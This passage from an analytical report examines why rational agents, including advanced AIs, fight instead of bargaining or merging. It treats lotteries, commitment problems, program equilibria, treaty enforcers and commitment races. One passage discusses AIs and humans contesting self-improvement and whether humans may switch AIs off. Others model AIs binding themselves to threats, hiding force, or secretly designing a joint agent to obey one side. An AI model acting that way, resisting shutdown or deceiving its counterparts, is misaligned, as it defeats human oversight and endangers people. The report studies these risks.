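The same reasoning covers more complicated conflicts, because however a conflict unfolds, each side has some overall chance of ending up with the stake, and a random draw can reproduce those chances without the destruction. It also covers risk-seeking agents, a point Powell credits to Fearon. In the earlier example, A's utility was the square of its share, and A and B could not agree on any division. But A values a 60 percent chance of the whole stake at 0.6 and war at only 0.5, while B values its 40 percent chance at 0.4 and war at 0.3, so both prefer the draw to war.

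Powell assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If they disagree as widely as in the earlier example, where A put its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B put A's chance at 0.4, no draw suits both. People who discuss AI conflict online have suggested that the two sides could instead accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real war over 1 percent of the resources. A would expect to win the simulation with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.6, so both would prefer it to war without having to settle which of them is right. But they would have to trust the simulation and give it accurate information about their forces, which raises the problems of inspection again.

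Other scholars put more weight on indivisibility. Goddard (2010), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, objects that rational-choice theories assume the problem away by reducing it to mechanisms within the bargaining process. As Powell describes her view, territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell replies that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but that this doesn't explain why they fight when drawing lots would be better for both.

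The reply works only if the agents care about nothing except who gets the stake and how much fighting destroys. Suppose B would feel disgraced by handing over a holy site without a fight, and would count the disgrace as a loss equal to half the site's value. The best draw A would accept gives B a 50 percent chance of keeping the site. B values this at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 it expects from war. No draw would suit both agents, and neither would a merger decided by a draw if B saw the merger as another kind of surrender.

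### When the loser fights anyway

Where a suitable draw exists, Powell thinks the real obstacle is that the loser may refuse to honour it. He compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both sides in a contract dispute the cost of a trial. Arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

Dai made a similar point in an online exchange with Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it. Slepnev had claimed that two agents go to war only if they lack common knowledge about who would win. Common knowledge means that each knows the odds, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Agents with that knowledge would agree to avoid the losses of war, so AIs that were better than humans at establishing common knowledge would be less likely to fight.

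Dai replied that this assumes a strong ability to enforce agreements. Suppose it is common knowledge that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers, and save $1 trillion each. But if nothing binds A to the result, it will attack even if it loses the roll. The chance that A takes over B then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

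This figure assumes that B surrenders if it loses the roll, but B may have no reason to. Suppose control of B is worth $20 trillion to each side. War is then worth $17 trillion to A and $1 trillion to B, and a roll that both honour is worth $18 trillion and $2 trillion. Whichever side loses the roll gets nothing by accepting the result and still expects a net gain from war, so it would fight, and every roll would lead to war. In general, a side that was willing to fight before an unenforced draw is still willing after losing it, because it faces the same choice as before.

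Dai also considered a side payment to B for letting A take over. With these numbers, B would accept anything above $1 trillion and A would pay up to $3 trillion. But once A controlled B, A could take the payment back. A side that gives up control of itself can't protect what it receives in return, whereas France could keep the money for Louisiana because it was still an independent state after the sale.

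If A and B could model each other very accurately, it would help them agree on the odds, so they could work out which draw to hold. It wouldn't make the loser accept the result, though it might let each side check beforehand whether the other would accept losing.

### Two AIs that each need 60 percent

Indivisible stakes seem at first to favour merging. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and nothing otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, either by fighting a devastating war or by splitting the universe evenly. (If each needed only 40 percent, an even split would satisfy both.)

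Merging with fixed weights may not avoid these two kinds of failure, because one of the AIs may refuse to merge. Suppose the merged agent would succeed with probability 0.95 if it pursued paperclips and 0.94 if it pursued staples. If it weights the two goals equally, it will always pursue paperclips, because that scores slightly higher. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. A slightly larger weight for staples would reverse the choice, and the paperclip AI would then refuse. No fixed weights make the merged agent prefer a mixture of the two plans, since without randomisation the attainable set isn't convex.

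Both founders could accept a coin toss between the two goals. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that AIs that represent groups may need a broader idea of rationality.

The founders can avoid this by randomising the weights. They agree on the odds, hand over their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and only then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that pursues only the winning goal. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI expects 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the staple AI expects 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47. The toss must come first because an agent already built with equal weights would prefer to skip it. By that agent's measure, pursuing paperclips scores 0.95, while the toss scores an average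 of 0.945.

Dai thought each AI would hold out for close to a 50 percent chance, which makes sense if they are equally strong. If one is weaker, it should accept any chance of success better than war would give it.

Two separate AIs can toss the same coin that a merged AI would. If something enforces the result, the winner takes over the resources it needs, and each AI can have the same chance of success as it would in a merger, so merging adds nothing. Without such enforcement, merging might help make the result binding, because both AIs give up their resources before the toss and the loser has nothing left to fight with. This would matter only if separate AIs couldn't make the result binding in some other way.

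Separate agents can also work together on the goals they share before they toss the coin. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) calls this a semi-cooperative deal. In an example with toy blocks, two agents both want to swap two blocks, but they want to move a third block to different places. Each values its whole goal at 12 units of work and would need 10 to achieve it alone. If they toss a coin at the start and the winner does all the work, each agent's expected utility is 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first do the swap together, with 2 units of work each, the winner needs only 2 more. The paper puts each agent's expected utility at 4, but this leaves out the loser's work on the swap. By the paper's own definition, it is 0.5 × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3, which is still three times as much as from tossing the coin at the start.

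These agents choose the odds that maximise the product of their gains over having no deal. They always choose a fair coin, even if one of them has much more to gain, because without a deal the blocks stay where they are. If failing to agree led to war, their relative strength would affect the odds. For the stake of 1, the rule maximises $(q-0.5)(0.7-q)$, where $q$ is A's chance of getting the stake. This gives A a 60 percent chance.

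According to the paper, a fair coin can be wasteful. If winning would gain one agent 10 and the other 4, a fair coin gives an average total gain of 7, while giving the first agent its goal yields 10. That agent could then pay the other some of its gain, so agents that can make side payments do better with them than with a lottery.

### What advanced agents might be unable to share

The AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists indivisible stakes among a few factors that might promote conflict between AI agents. But several of the most likely examples can be divided.

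Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would find it difficult to compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans can switch them off, because any concession shifts power, as control of the Golan Heights did in 1967. But an AI could improve itself by a limited amount, or accept a switch that works only under certain conditions. Such compromises are hard because the side that gains power may use it to demand more, and the other side again lacks a promise it can rely on.

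Only one agent can be the first to reach a new source of energy, but several agents can share the energy. Similarly, only one agent can have the final say over the world's weapons, but the others may mostly want resources and safety, which the controlling agent could give them, though they would have to trust it to keep doing so.

Sacred values are less clear. People often treat holy places as indivisible, but Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that they think of sacred land differently from houses of worship or holy objects, which have clear boundaries, so he is more optimistic about settling disputes over land. If he is right, even a sacred stake may be easier to divide than the parties claim. It is not known whether AI agents would hold anything sacred, though developers could presumably train one to treat some rule as absolute.

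The best candidates for indivisible stakes are goals that contradict each other, such as the two 60 percent goals, or one agent's wish to preserve something that another wants to destroy. An agent that cares about nothing else is also hard to compensate. The staple AI would accept computing power or territory only if they might help it reach 60 percent, and they can't once the universe is divided for good. It would then accept only a better chance of reaching its goal, which a lottery provides.

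An agent with even a modest interest in something else is easier to bargain with. Suppose the staple AI would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war. If it loses the coin toss instead, the paperclip AI needs only 60 percent of the universe and could leave the rest to the staple AI. If the staple AI values that remainder more than 30 percent as much as winning the war, it would rather accept the result than fight, even if nobody enforces it. It would honour the toss only under compulsion if the remainder were worth nothing to it.

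## Promises that cannot be enforced

Two agents can know everything about each other and be competing for something they can divide however they like, yet still fight because one can't trust the other to keep a deal. People and firms can usually rely on courts to enforce their deals, but two agents with no authority above them will keep a promise only while they have their own reasons to, and those reasons can disappear when circumstances change.

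Powell worried that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label that explains nothing. He argued that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Commitment problems may also explain long wars better than private information does, since enemies learn about each other as they fight. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Fearon, who studied these wars, observed that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well.

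### When one side is about to become stronger

Suppose A is stronger today and B will be stronger tomorrow. B would like to avoid a war by promising A a generous share of everything from now on. But A knows that B can demand better terms once it is stronger, so A may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is original to this report. A and B share a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. Each values a benefit 0.9 times as much if it comes one period later, so the whole flow is worth 10. The winner of a war gets the entire flow, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.3 from the next period on.

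If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and B expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the war destroys 2 of the 10.

If A stays peaceful, B can give it the whole flow for the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, B could get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 4 for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A. If B instead leaves A only the 2 that A could then get by fighting, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Both figures are below the 6 that A can get by attacking now, so A attacks.

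A binding treaty would prevent this war if it gave A between 6 and 8 and B the remaining 2 to 4. For example, A could take 70 percent of the flow in every period. A merged agent that devoted 70 percent of the flow to A's goals would do equally well. Either arrangement avoids the whole loss of 2, a fifth of everything at stake. In the earlier example of hidden war costs, the expected loss was only a twentieth of the stake, even when A was very unsure about B.

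Powell gives a general condition for such wars. Let $M_A(t)$ and $M_B(t)$ be what A and B can each secure by fighting at time $t$, let $V$ be the value of the whole flow, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which is 0.9 here. If power is shifting towards B, no peaceful bargain can hold when

$$\delta M_B(t+1)-M_B(t) \;>\; V-\left[M_A(t)+M_B(t)\right].$$

The left side measures how much stronger B is about to become. The right side is the value that peace would save. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2.

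Peace is easier to keep when war is more destructive, but A would still attack if each side lost 1.7 by fighting, which together is about a third of the total value. A slower shift also helps. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in four equal steps instead of one, B could barely keep the peace by giving A the whole flow until the shift was complete and 40 percent of it afterwards. That offer would be worth about 6.06 to A. With three steps, B's best offer would be worth about 5.63, and A would attack.

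The balance of power may shift faster between AI agents than between states. A state usually takes years to overtake a rival, whereas an AI agent might do so as soon as it found a better way to use its computers. If the leading agent expected a breakthrough to let its rival dominate it permanently, it would have a strong reason to attack first, even if the rival sincerely promised to be generous.

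More accurate mutual modelling doesn't solve this problem by itself. A and B already know everything relevant in the example, and A attacks because it correctly predicts what B will do. If A hadn't noticed that B was about to grow stronger, it would have accepted a peaceful division. Modelling helps only if B would keep its promises even when it no longer had to, and A can see this in B's design. B would benefit from such a design, since a treaty could give it up to 4, while war gives it 2.

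B could also try to pay A in advance. If B already had something worth 5 that it could transfer today, A wouldn't need to trust B to pay later. But this would work only if B couldn't take the payment back once it was stronger.

A shift of power within one side can also cause a war. In another of Powell's models, the faction that controls a state decides whether to fight, and winning a war makes it more likely to stay in control. Suppose whichever faction is in control keeps 80 percent of what the state gets. The current rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in control under peace and a 90 percent chance after a victory. The state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 percent of the stake. The state as a whole should accept any share above 48 percent, but the two sides fight because its rulers demand at least 71 percent and the enemy will concede at most 68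 percent.

The losing faction would pay the rulers to accept peace, but it can't promise to keep paying them if it takes power. An AI agent could have the same problem if several groups of people, or several copies with different instructions, competed to control it.

### When attacking first is an advantage

Power can also shift because one side waits. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. In the running example, A would normally win with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A therefore expects 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from attacking first, and B expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. A division that kept both from attacking would have to give them at least 1.1 in total, but the whole stake is only 1.

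If the advantage is $f$, no division is safe when $2f$ is greater than the total cost of war. Powell measures the cost as the fraction $d$ of the stake that war destroys, so his condition is $2f(1-d)>d$.

Both sides still prefer some deals to war, such as one that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. But either side could accept the deal and then attack. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. The payoffs below assume that A and B have agreed on that division and must each decide whether to keep the peace or attack. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and if both attack, neither gains an advantage.

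| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.45 |
| A attacks | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.30 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

Mutual modelling could help more here than with a shift that happens over time, because an attack is less effective if the victim sees it coming. In this example, a peaceful division becomes possible once the advantage of attacking first falls from 15 points to 10. But if the advantage comes from speed instead of surprise, the victim may know the attack is coming and still be unable to stop it.

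### When the stake is a source of power

A concession can weaken the side that makes it, and so lead to another demand. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. In 1996 Fearon showed that a state in this position doesn't always have reason to fight over the first concession, even though it can't trust its rival to stop there.

In Fearon's model, one state makes a new demand for territory in every round, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. The more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win. Fearon found that the two states never fight if the chance of winning rises smoothly with the territory held. In each round, the first state demands the most that its rival will accept rather than fight, so the rival keeps losing territory. This may be terrible for the rival, but the two states don't destroy any value.

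Powell shows that the result depends on the chance of winning changing smoothly as territory changes hands. If one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump in that chance, the weaker side may fight to keep it. In Fearon's version, any jump is enough if both sides are patient, because he treats war as causing a one-time loss, which is trivial compared with an endless flow of benefits. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the whole flow.

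Whether a jump causes war then depends on its size and on who makes the offers. If the state demanding territory makes them, it takes all the gains from peace, and any jump can cause a war between patient states. If the state giving up territory makes them, it keeps those gains, so war requires a jump of at least $d/(1-d)$. When war destroys a fifth of the value ($d = 0.2$), that is 25 percentage points, and Powell considers jumps of this size less plausible.

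AI agents could use much of what they might contest, such as computers and electricity, to become stronger as well as to pursue their goals. They could transfer most of these resources in small amounts, which favors peace if Fearon's result applies. A crucial discovery, or the last factory that can make some essential part, would be harder to hand over in stages.

Even when peace holds without enforcement, both sides have to keep paying for arms to deter an attack. Enforcement would save them this expense, among other costs. Powell shows that one side may prefer war if deterrence costs more than fighting.

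### Shifting power in the laboratory

Most historical wars involved both secrets and broken trust, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) designed laboratory experiments to separate the two. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was about to shift, private information did not significantly change how often conflict occurred. Quek also compared the results with Japan's decision-making before it went to war with the United States in 1941, and concluded that the different methods produced consistent evidence.

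This result supports the idea that commitment problems can cause conflict even without private information. It is weaker evidence that private information is harmless. A player with good reason to attack before it loses its advantage may care little about what it doesn't know, so private information could matter more when power is stable. The experiment also involved people, who can't show each other their source code as AI agents might.

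### Programs that bind themselves

Software might be able to make promises that people can't. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the kind of game described earlier, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise doesn't.

In the table above, "cooperate" means keeping the peace. If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and neither attacks. If A submits a different program, the texts don't match and B's program attacks, so A gets at most 0.50 instead of 0.60. If B switches instead, it gets at most 0.30 rather than 0.40. Neither gains by switching, so mutual peace is an equilibrium, even though they play only once and no court enforces it.

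Tennenholtz then proved that the same method works in any game, for any plan that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton later extended the approach to agents with private information. In their proof, matching programs again carry out the plan and punish any player that submits a different program.

The punishments never have to happen, but the programs must be able to carry them out. This is much easier to assume in a game than in the world. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs doesn't necessarily carry out the actions they choose, so A still has to know that B obeys the program it submitted. In the example of shifting power, B's program would also have to keep controlling B's actions after B became strong. If B could replace it then, A would be relying on an ordinary promise again.

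Peace that depends on matching texts is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a single character would fight, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) developed a two-player version of the more robust programs described earlier, which check how an opponent would act instead of comparing texts.

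Programs in Tennenholtz's model also can't run a joint lottery, because each can randomise only by itself. If A and B each tossed their own coin to decide whether to claim an indivisible stake, both would claim it a quarter of the time. To avoid this, they would need a shared coin that both programs could read.

#### Commitments that depend on each other

A legal contract is also a conditional commitment, because each party agrees to be bound only if the other does. But when conditions refer to each other, there may be no outcome that satisfies them all, or more than one. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. Suppose the first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays at home. No outcome satisfies both conditions. Suppose instead that each will go if and only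 if the other does. Then two outcomes satisfy both conditions, because they could both go or both stay at home.

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proposed simple devices for making conditional commitments that avoid such tangles. They used these devices to prove the theorem that Clifton and colleagues use in their list of causes of conflict. The devices needn't be software. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, mentions shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. Cutting prices then wins no customers, and every shop does best to charge the monopoly price. This benefits the shops at their customers' expense, and people might similarly lose out from commitments that AI agents made to each other.

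In the worked case, these results mean that B could commit to giving A 70 percent of the flow if A commits not to attack. This would eliminate the whole loss of 2 without a merger.

However, the theorems show only that peace is possible. In the table above, two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by being the only one to keep the peace. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, every outcome can be an equilibrium if incompatible commitments leave everyone with the worst possible payoff. Two agents that can both bind themselves may also commit to conflicting demands, which enforcement cannot fix.

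### Tools for merging that also enforce treaties

A merger of the kind Dai proposed is safe only if each founder can check what the new agent will pursue and can transfer its assets to that agent without giving the other founder a chance to seize them.

But founders that can do this can also build the treaty-enforcing referee suggested earlier. They check its goals and transfer part of their assets to it in the same way. If B breaks the treaty, the referee uses those assets against B.

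To merge safely, agents must be able to check a jointly built agent and transfer assets to it safely. If they can do both, they can also enforce a treaty. If they lack either ability, they may be unable to enforce a treaty, but they can't safely merge either. In both cases, the inability to enforce promises gives them little reason to prefer a merger to a settlement.

This is an informal argument, and it would fail if a merger needed substantially less of this technology than a treaty does.

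#### Is a new agent easier to check?

Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to verify than an existing one is plausible, since both founders can watch every step of its construction and choose a design that is easy to understand. This is a good reason to rely on a jointly built agent instead of an existing rival's promise. But a treaty enforcer would also be a new agent, and the founders could watch its construction just as closely.

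The one real difference between a complete merger and a treaty is that a merger leaves the founders with nothing to misuse, so nobody has to keep watching them. Under a treaty, they keep some of their assets and their old, unverified code, so the enforcer has to keep monitoring them. It can judge them by what they do without understanding their code, but monitoring takes resources and sometimes fails.

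The founders could reduce the burden by replacing themselves. While B watches, A could build a successor that pursues A's goals but always keeps the treaty, and B could do the same while A watches. The result would be two new agents whose designs both founders had checked. Checking two agents instead of one might be twice the work, but they would do it only once. If the founders can verify that an agent maximises a weighted sum of two sets of goals, they could presumably also verify that an agent pursues one set within agreed limits. Nobody seems to have compared the difficulty of the two tasks.

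#### Handing over assets without being robbed

Handing over weapons looks like another case of bargaining over a source of power, because the founder that goes first becomes weaker. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of force, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total force. If A gives up 10 units before B gives up any, B's chance rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

The founders can avoid this if the joint agent defends whichever of them is attacked. After A has handed over 10 units, A and the joint agent still have 50 between them, so B's chance of winning is no higher than before. B can then hand over 10 units just as safely, and they can continue in small steps. This works only if the joint agent can use the assets as soon as it gets them, but a merger would require the same.

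The founders can also stop handing over units at any point. If each hands over 20 units, the joint agent has 40 and each founder has 30. A founder that attacks then faces 70 units and wins with probability 0.3, compared with 0.5 at the beginning.

#### Hidden assets and faulty checks

A founder might hand over everything it has declared and keep a secret reserve. Suppose A and B have agreed on equal shares, a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B has hidden some force beyond its 50 declared units. B gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 0.6. The reserve it needs to reach that chance depends on how much the founders have handed over.

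| Declared force held by the joint agent | Hidden force B needs before an attack pays |
|---|---|
| None | More than 25 units |
| 40 of 100 units | More than 75 units |
| All 100 units | More than 150 units |

A complete merger therefore gives the best protection against hidden assets, but moving from no joint agent to one with 40 units already triples the reserve B needs. Merging completely helps further only if B has hidden between one and a half and three times as much force as it declared, and a rival that can hide that much is a serious problem under any arrangement.

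The opposite is true if the check on the joint agent fails. Suppose B has secretly designed the agent to obey B. If the joint agent has 40 units, B controls 70 units, including those 40, and A has 30, so A still expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war. After a complete merger, A has nothing to fight with and gets nothing. A founder that worries more about a flaw in the new agent than about a hidden arsenal therefore has reason to hand over only part of its force.

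The figures are based on the assumption that force simply adds up. But one undiscovered weakness in software might let a small attacker defeat a much larger defender. The quality of the code, which both arrangements depend on, would then matter more than the amounts handed over.

#### Mergers in all but name

An enforcer that can defeat either founder seems a lot like a government. Someone could object that A and B have effectively merged, and that if the enforcer prevents a war, this should count as a benefit of merging.

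The strength of the objection depends on how much force the enforcer has to control, which may be less than one would expect. In the example of shifting power, A attacks because B's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7. Suppose a treaty worth 6 to A gives it the whole flow in the current period and about 56 percent afterwards, and the enforcer joins A against B if B tries to change the terms. B will keep to the treaty if its chance of winning is no more than about 0.54. If there are 100 units of force next period and B would have had 70 of them, the enforcer needs to control about 16 of those 70, and B can keep the rest. If B's chance had been about to rise to 0.95, the enforcer would need about 41.

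B can't solve this by promising to hand over the units next period, because it might break that promise too. The enforcer must get control today of the sources of B's future strength, such as some of the factories that will build its weapons. If B's growth depends on something only B can control, such as an idea it hasn't had yet, a partial handover may not work. B might then have to place the development of its future self under joint control, which would be most of a merger.

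In other cases, the enforcer controls a minority of the force, and A and B use the rest of their resources as they please. They can keep their own plans, disagree about what is likely to happen, and trade with each other. One could call this a partial merger, but merging the remaining assets would improve enforcement only by saving the resources A and B spend watching each other and by protecting better against very large hidden reserves.

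## Incompatible demands between fully informed agents

An enforcer can make two agents keep a treaty, but first they have to agree on one. In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Even if both know all this, can split the stake at any point and can rely on every promise, each still wants the division in that range that gives it the most. If A commits to accepting no less than 0.68 and B to accepting no less than 0.48, their demands add up to 1.16, which is more than the whole stake, so they fight.

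Two agents can make incompatible demands without either being foolish. In the table below, whose numbers are invented, each agent commits to a tough or a soft demand without seeing the other's choice. Two soft agents split the stake even-handedly, 0.6 to 0.4. A tough agent facing a soft one gets 0.08 more than it would from that split, and two tough agents go to war. A's payoff comes first.

| | B is soft | B is tough |
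|---|---|---|
| A is soft | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A is tough | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

A gains 0.08 by being tough if B is soft, and loses only 0.02 by being tough if B is tough. So A should be tough whenever it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to be soft, and the same goes for B. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be soft, both will be tough, and their war will destroy 0.2. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

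The table has two peaceful equilibria. In each, one agent is tough and the other is soft, but A and B prefer different ones. In a third equilibrium, each agent is tough 80 percent of the time. War then breaks out in 64 percent of encounters and destroys about 0.13 on average, more than twice the loss in the earlier examples of private information. A more destructive war makes both agents more careful. If fighting destroyed 0.3 for each side and the demands stayed the same, each would be tough about 27 percent of the time in this equilibrium, and the average destruction would fall to about 0.04.

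### Locking in a demand

The earlier example of two AIs that each lock a successor into claiming 60 percent of a resource comes from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AIs. Each AI could try to avoid the clash by adding an escape clause, so that its successor demands 60 percent unless the other AI has already made an incompatible commitment. But each may worry that a rival who sees the clause will demand more to trigger it, which gives it a reason to leave the clause out.

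Better commitment makes the problem of incompatible demands worse because an agent that can't bind itself can still back down when it sees the other's demand. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't commit herself to doing it, but an AI that can alter its own code might be able to bind itself to a threat. For this reason, Clifton and colleagues warn that making AIs better at commitment could increase the losses from conflict overall.

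Disclosure doesn't solve the problem either, because even if A can inspect B's army, it can't inspect a choice that B hasn't made yet. In their poster *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that devices for conditional commitment and conditional disclosure help agents cooperate but aren't sufficient, because the agents may still aim for different equilibria.

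### Racing to commit first

If A commits to demanding 0.69 and B learns of this in time, B can accept 0.31 or fight for 0.30, so it accepts. If B commits first to demanding 0.49, A settles for 0.51. Either agent therefore gets 0.18 more by committing first than by letting the other do so, which is almost the whole bargaining range.

In a commitment race, each agent tries to bind itself before the others do because it gains by committing early. Kokotajlo describes agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. The agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but they may bind themselves while they still know little about each other, and some of the resulting commitments may be disastrous for everyone.

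An agent counts as moving second if it has learned about the other's commitment by the time it makes its own, even if the other commits at a later date. If A adapts on Monday to a demand that it predicts B will make on Tuesday, B has in effect moved first.

One objection is that people rarely fight over clashing threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that AIs could make more devastating commitments than people can, that some would be harder to retaliate against, and that they might care less about their reputations. He adds that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

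### When both agents want only what is fair

Agents could avoid a race by asking for no more than a fair share, but they may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that change themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

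The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the single stake, both solutions give A 0.6. They differ in the earlier example with two sites, where A values X at 8 and Y at 2, B values X at 3 and Y at 7, and each side starts with half of each site, which it values at 5 in total.

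The Nash solution is the simple swap, which gives A all of X and B all of Y, for gains of 3 and 2. A could gain at most about 3.57 without leaving B worse off than at the start, and B could gain at most about 3.13 without leaving A worse off. The swap therefore gives A 84 percent of its largest possible gain and B only 64 percent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A returns a sixteenth of X to B, and both get 70 percent. Both standards are respectable, but if A insists on the Nash solution and B on Kalai–Smorodinsky, they deadlock over a sixteenth of one site. Without a trade, A forgoes a gain of at least 2.5 and B a gain of at least 2.

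According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, AIs might evolve such standards in training, copy them from people who refuse unfair offers, or get commitments to them from their overseers. Refusing unfair offers makes sense for an agent that would otherwise be easy to exploit. But developers who work separately have no particular reason to produce matching standards. The article cites an example from Stastny and colleagues (2021) in which even the same training procedure produced incompatible rules, because the systems started out with random differences.

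People from different societies also differ in what they consider a reasonable offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The article reports that average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. There is some evidence that people cooperate less across cultures than within them, but distrust of strangers could also explain it.

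Agents that try to settle such a disagreement by choosing a standard together face another bargaining problem, however intelligent they are, because each standard favours one of them. They would face a further bargaining problem in agreeing on a method for choosing the standard. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could commit in advance to a series of further negotiations, each beginning only if the previous one fails. This gives the agents more chances to agree, though they could deadlock every time.

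### Whether better prediction helps

Two agents clash only if both commit without knowing what the other will do. If A can predict that B will demand 0.49, it can accept 0.51 and avoid the war. The division is uneven, but what matters for a merger is whether anything is destroyed, and here prediction prevents the whole loss.

However, if B knows that A will predict its demand and adapt, B can exploit this by demanding 0.49. Because it can predict B, A then gets 0.09 less than it would from an even-handed split, and it would have done better to ignore B. If both agents decide to ignore each other, neither adapts, and they fight. It is also unclear what there is to predict, since each agent's choice depends on the other's until one of them stops reacting.

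Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. One slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth nothing. Each owner submits a program, and the programs can read each other perfectly, but only after the owners have chosen them. A flexible program insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on the other owner's favourite. If both owners think they are likely to face a flexible program, both submit programs that never give way, and the meeting doesn't happen.

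*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being manipulated if it committed before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap only slightly, the proposed solution can prevent the overlap from causing a disaster.

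An agent can also make racing unprofitable by sometimes refusing an unfair demand. Clifton and colleagues mention a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. In a simple version using the running example, A considers a 0.6 to 0.4 split fair, and B demands 0.45. A commits to accepting with a probability just under two-thirds and fighting otherwise. B then expects at most 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 0.4. If B sincerely thinks it deserves 0.45 and won't lower its demand, they fight about a third of the time and destroy about 0.07 on average instead of 0.2.

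Accurate modelling makes this policy much more useful, because B can predict that it won't gain from its demand. So superhuman modelling probably helps agents that are still deciding what to demand, especially if their standards of fairness are similar. It can do little to help two agents that have already committed to incompatible demands.

### Keeping the demands but not the war

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. It makes their disagreement less harmful without resolving it.

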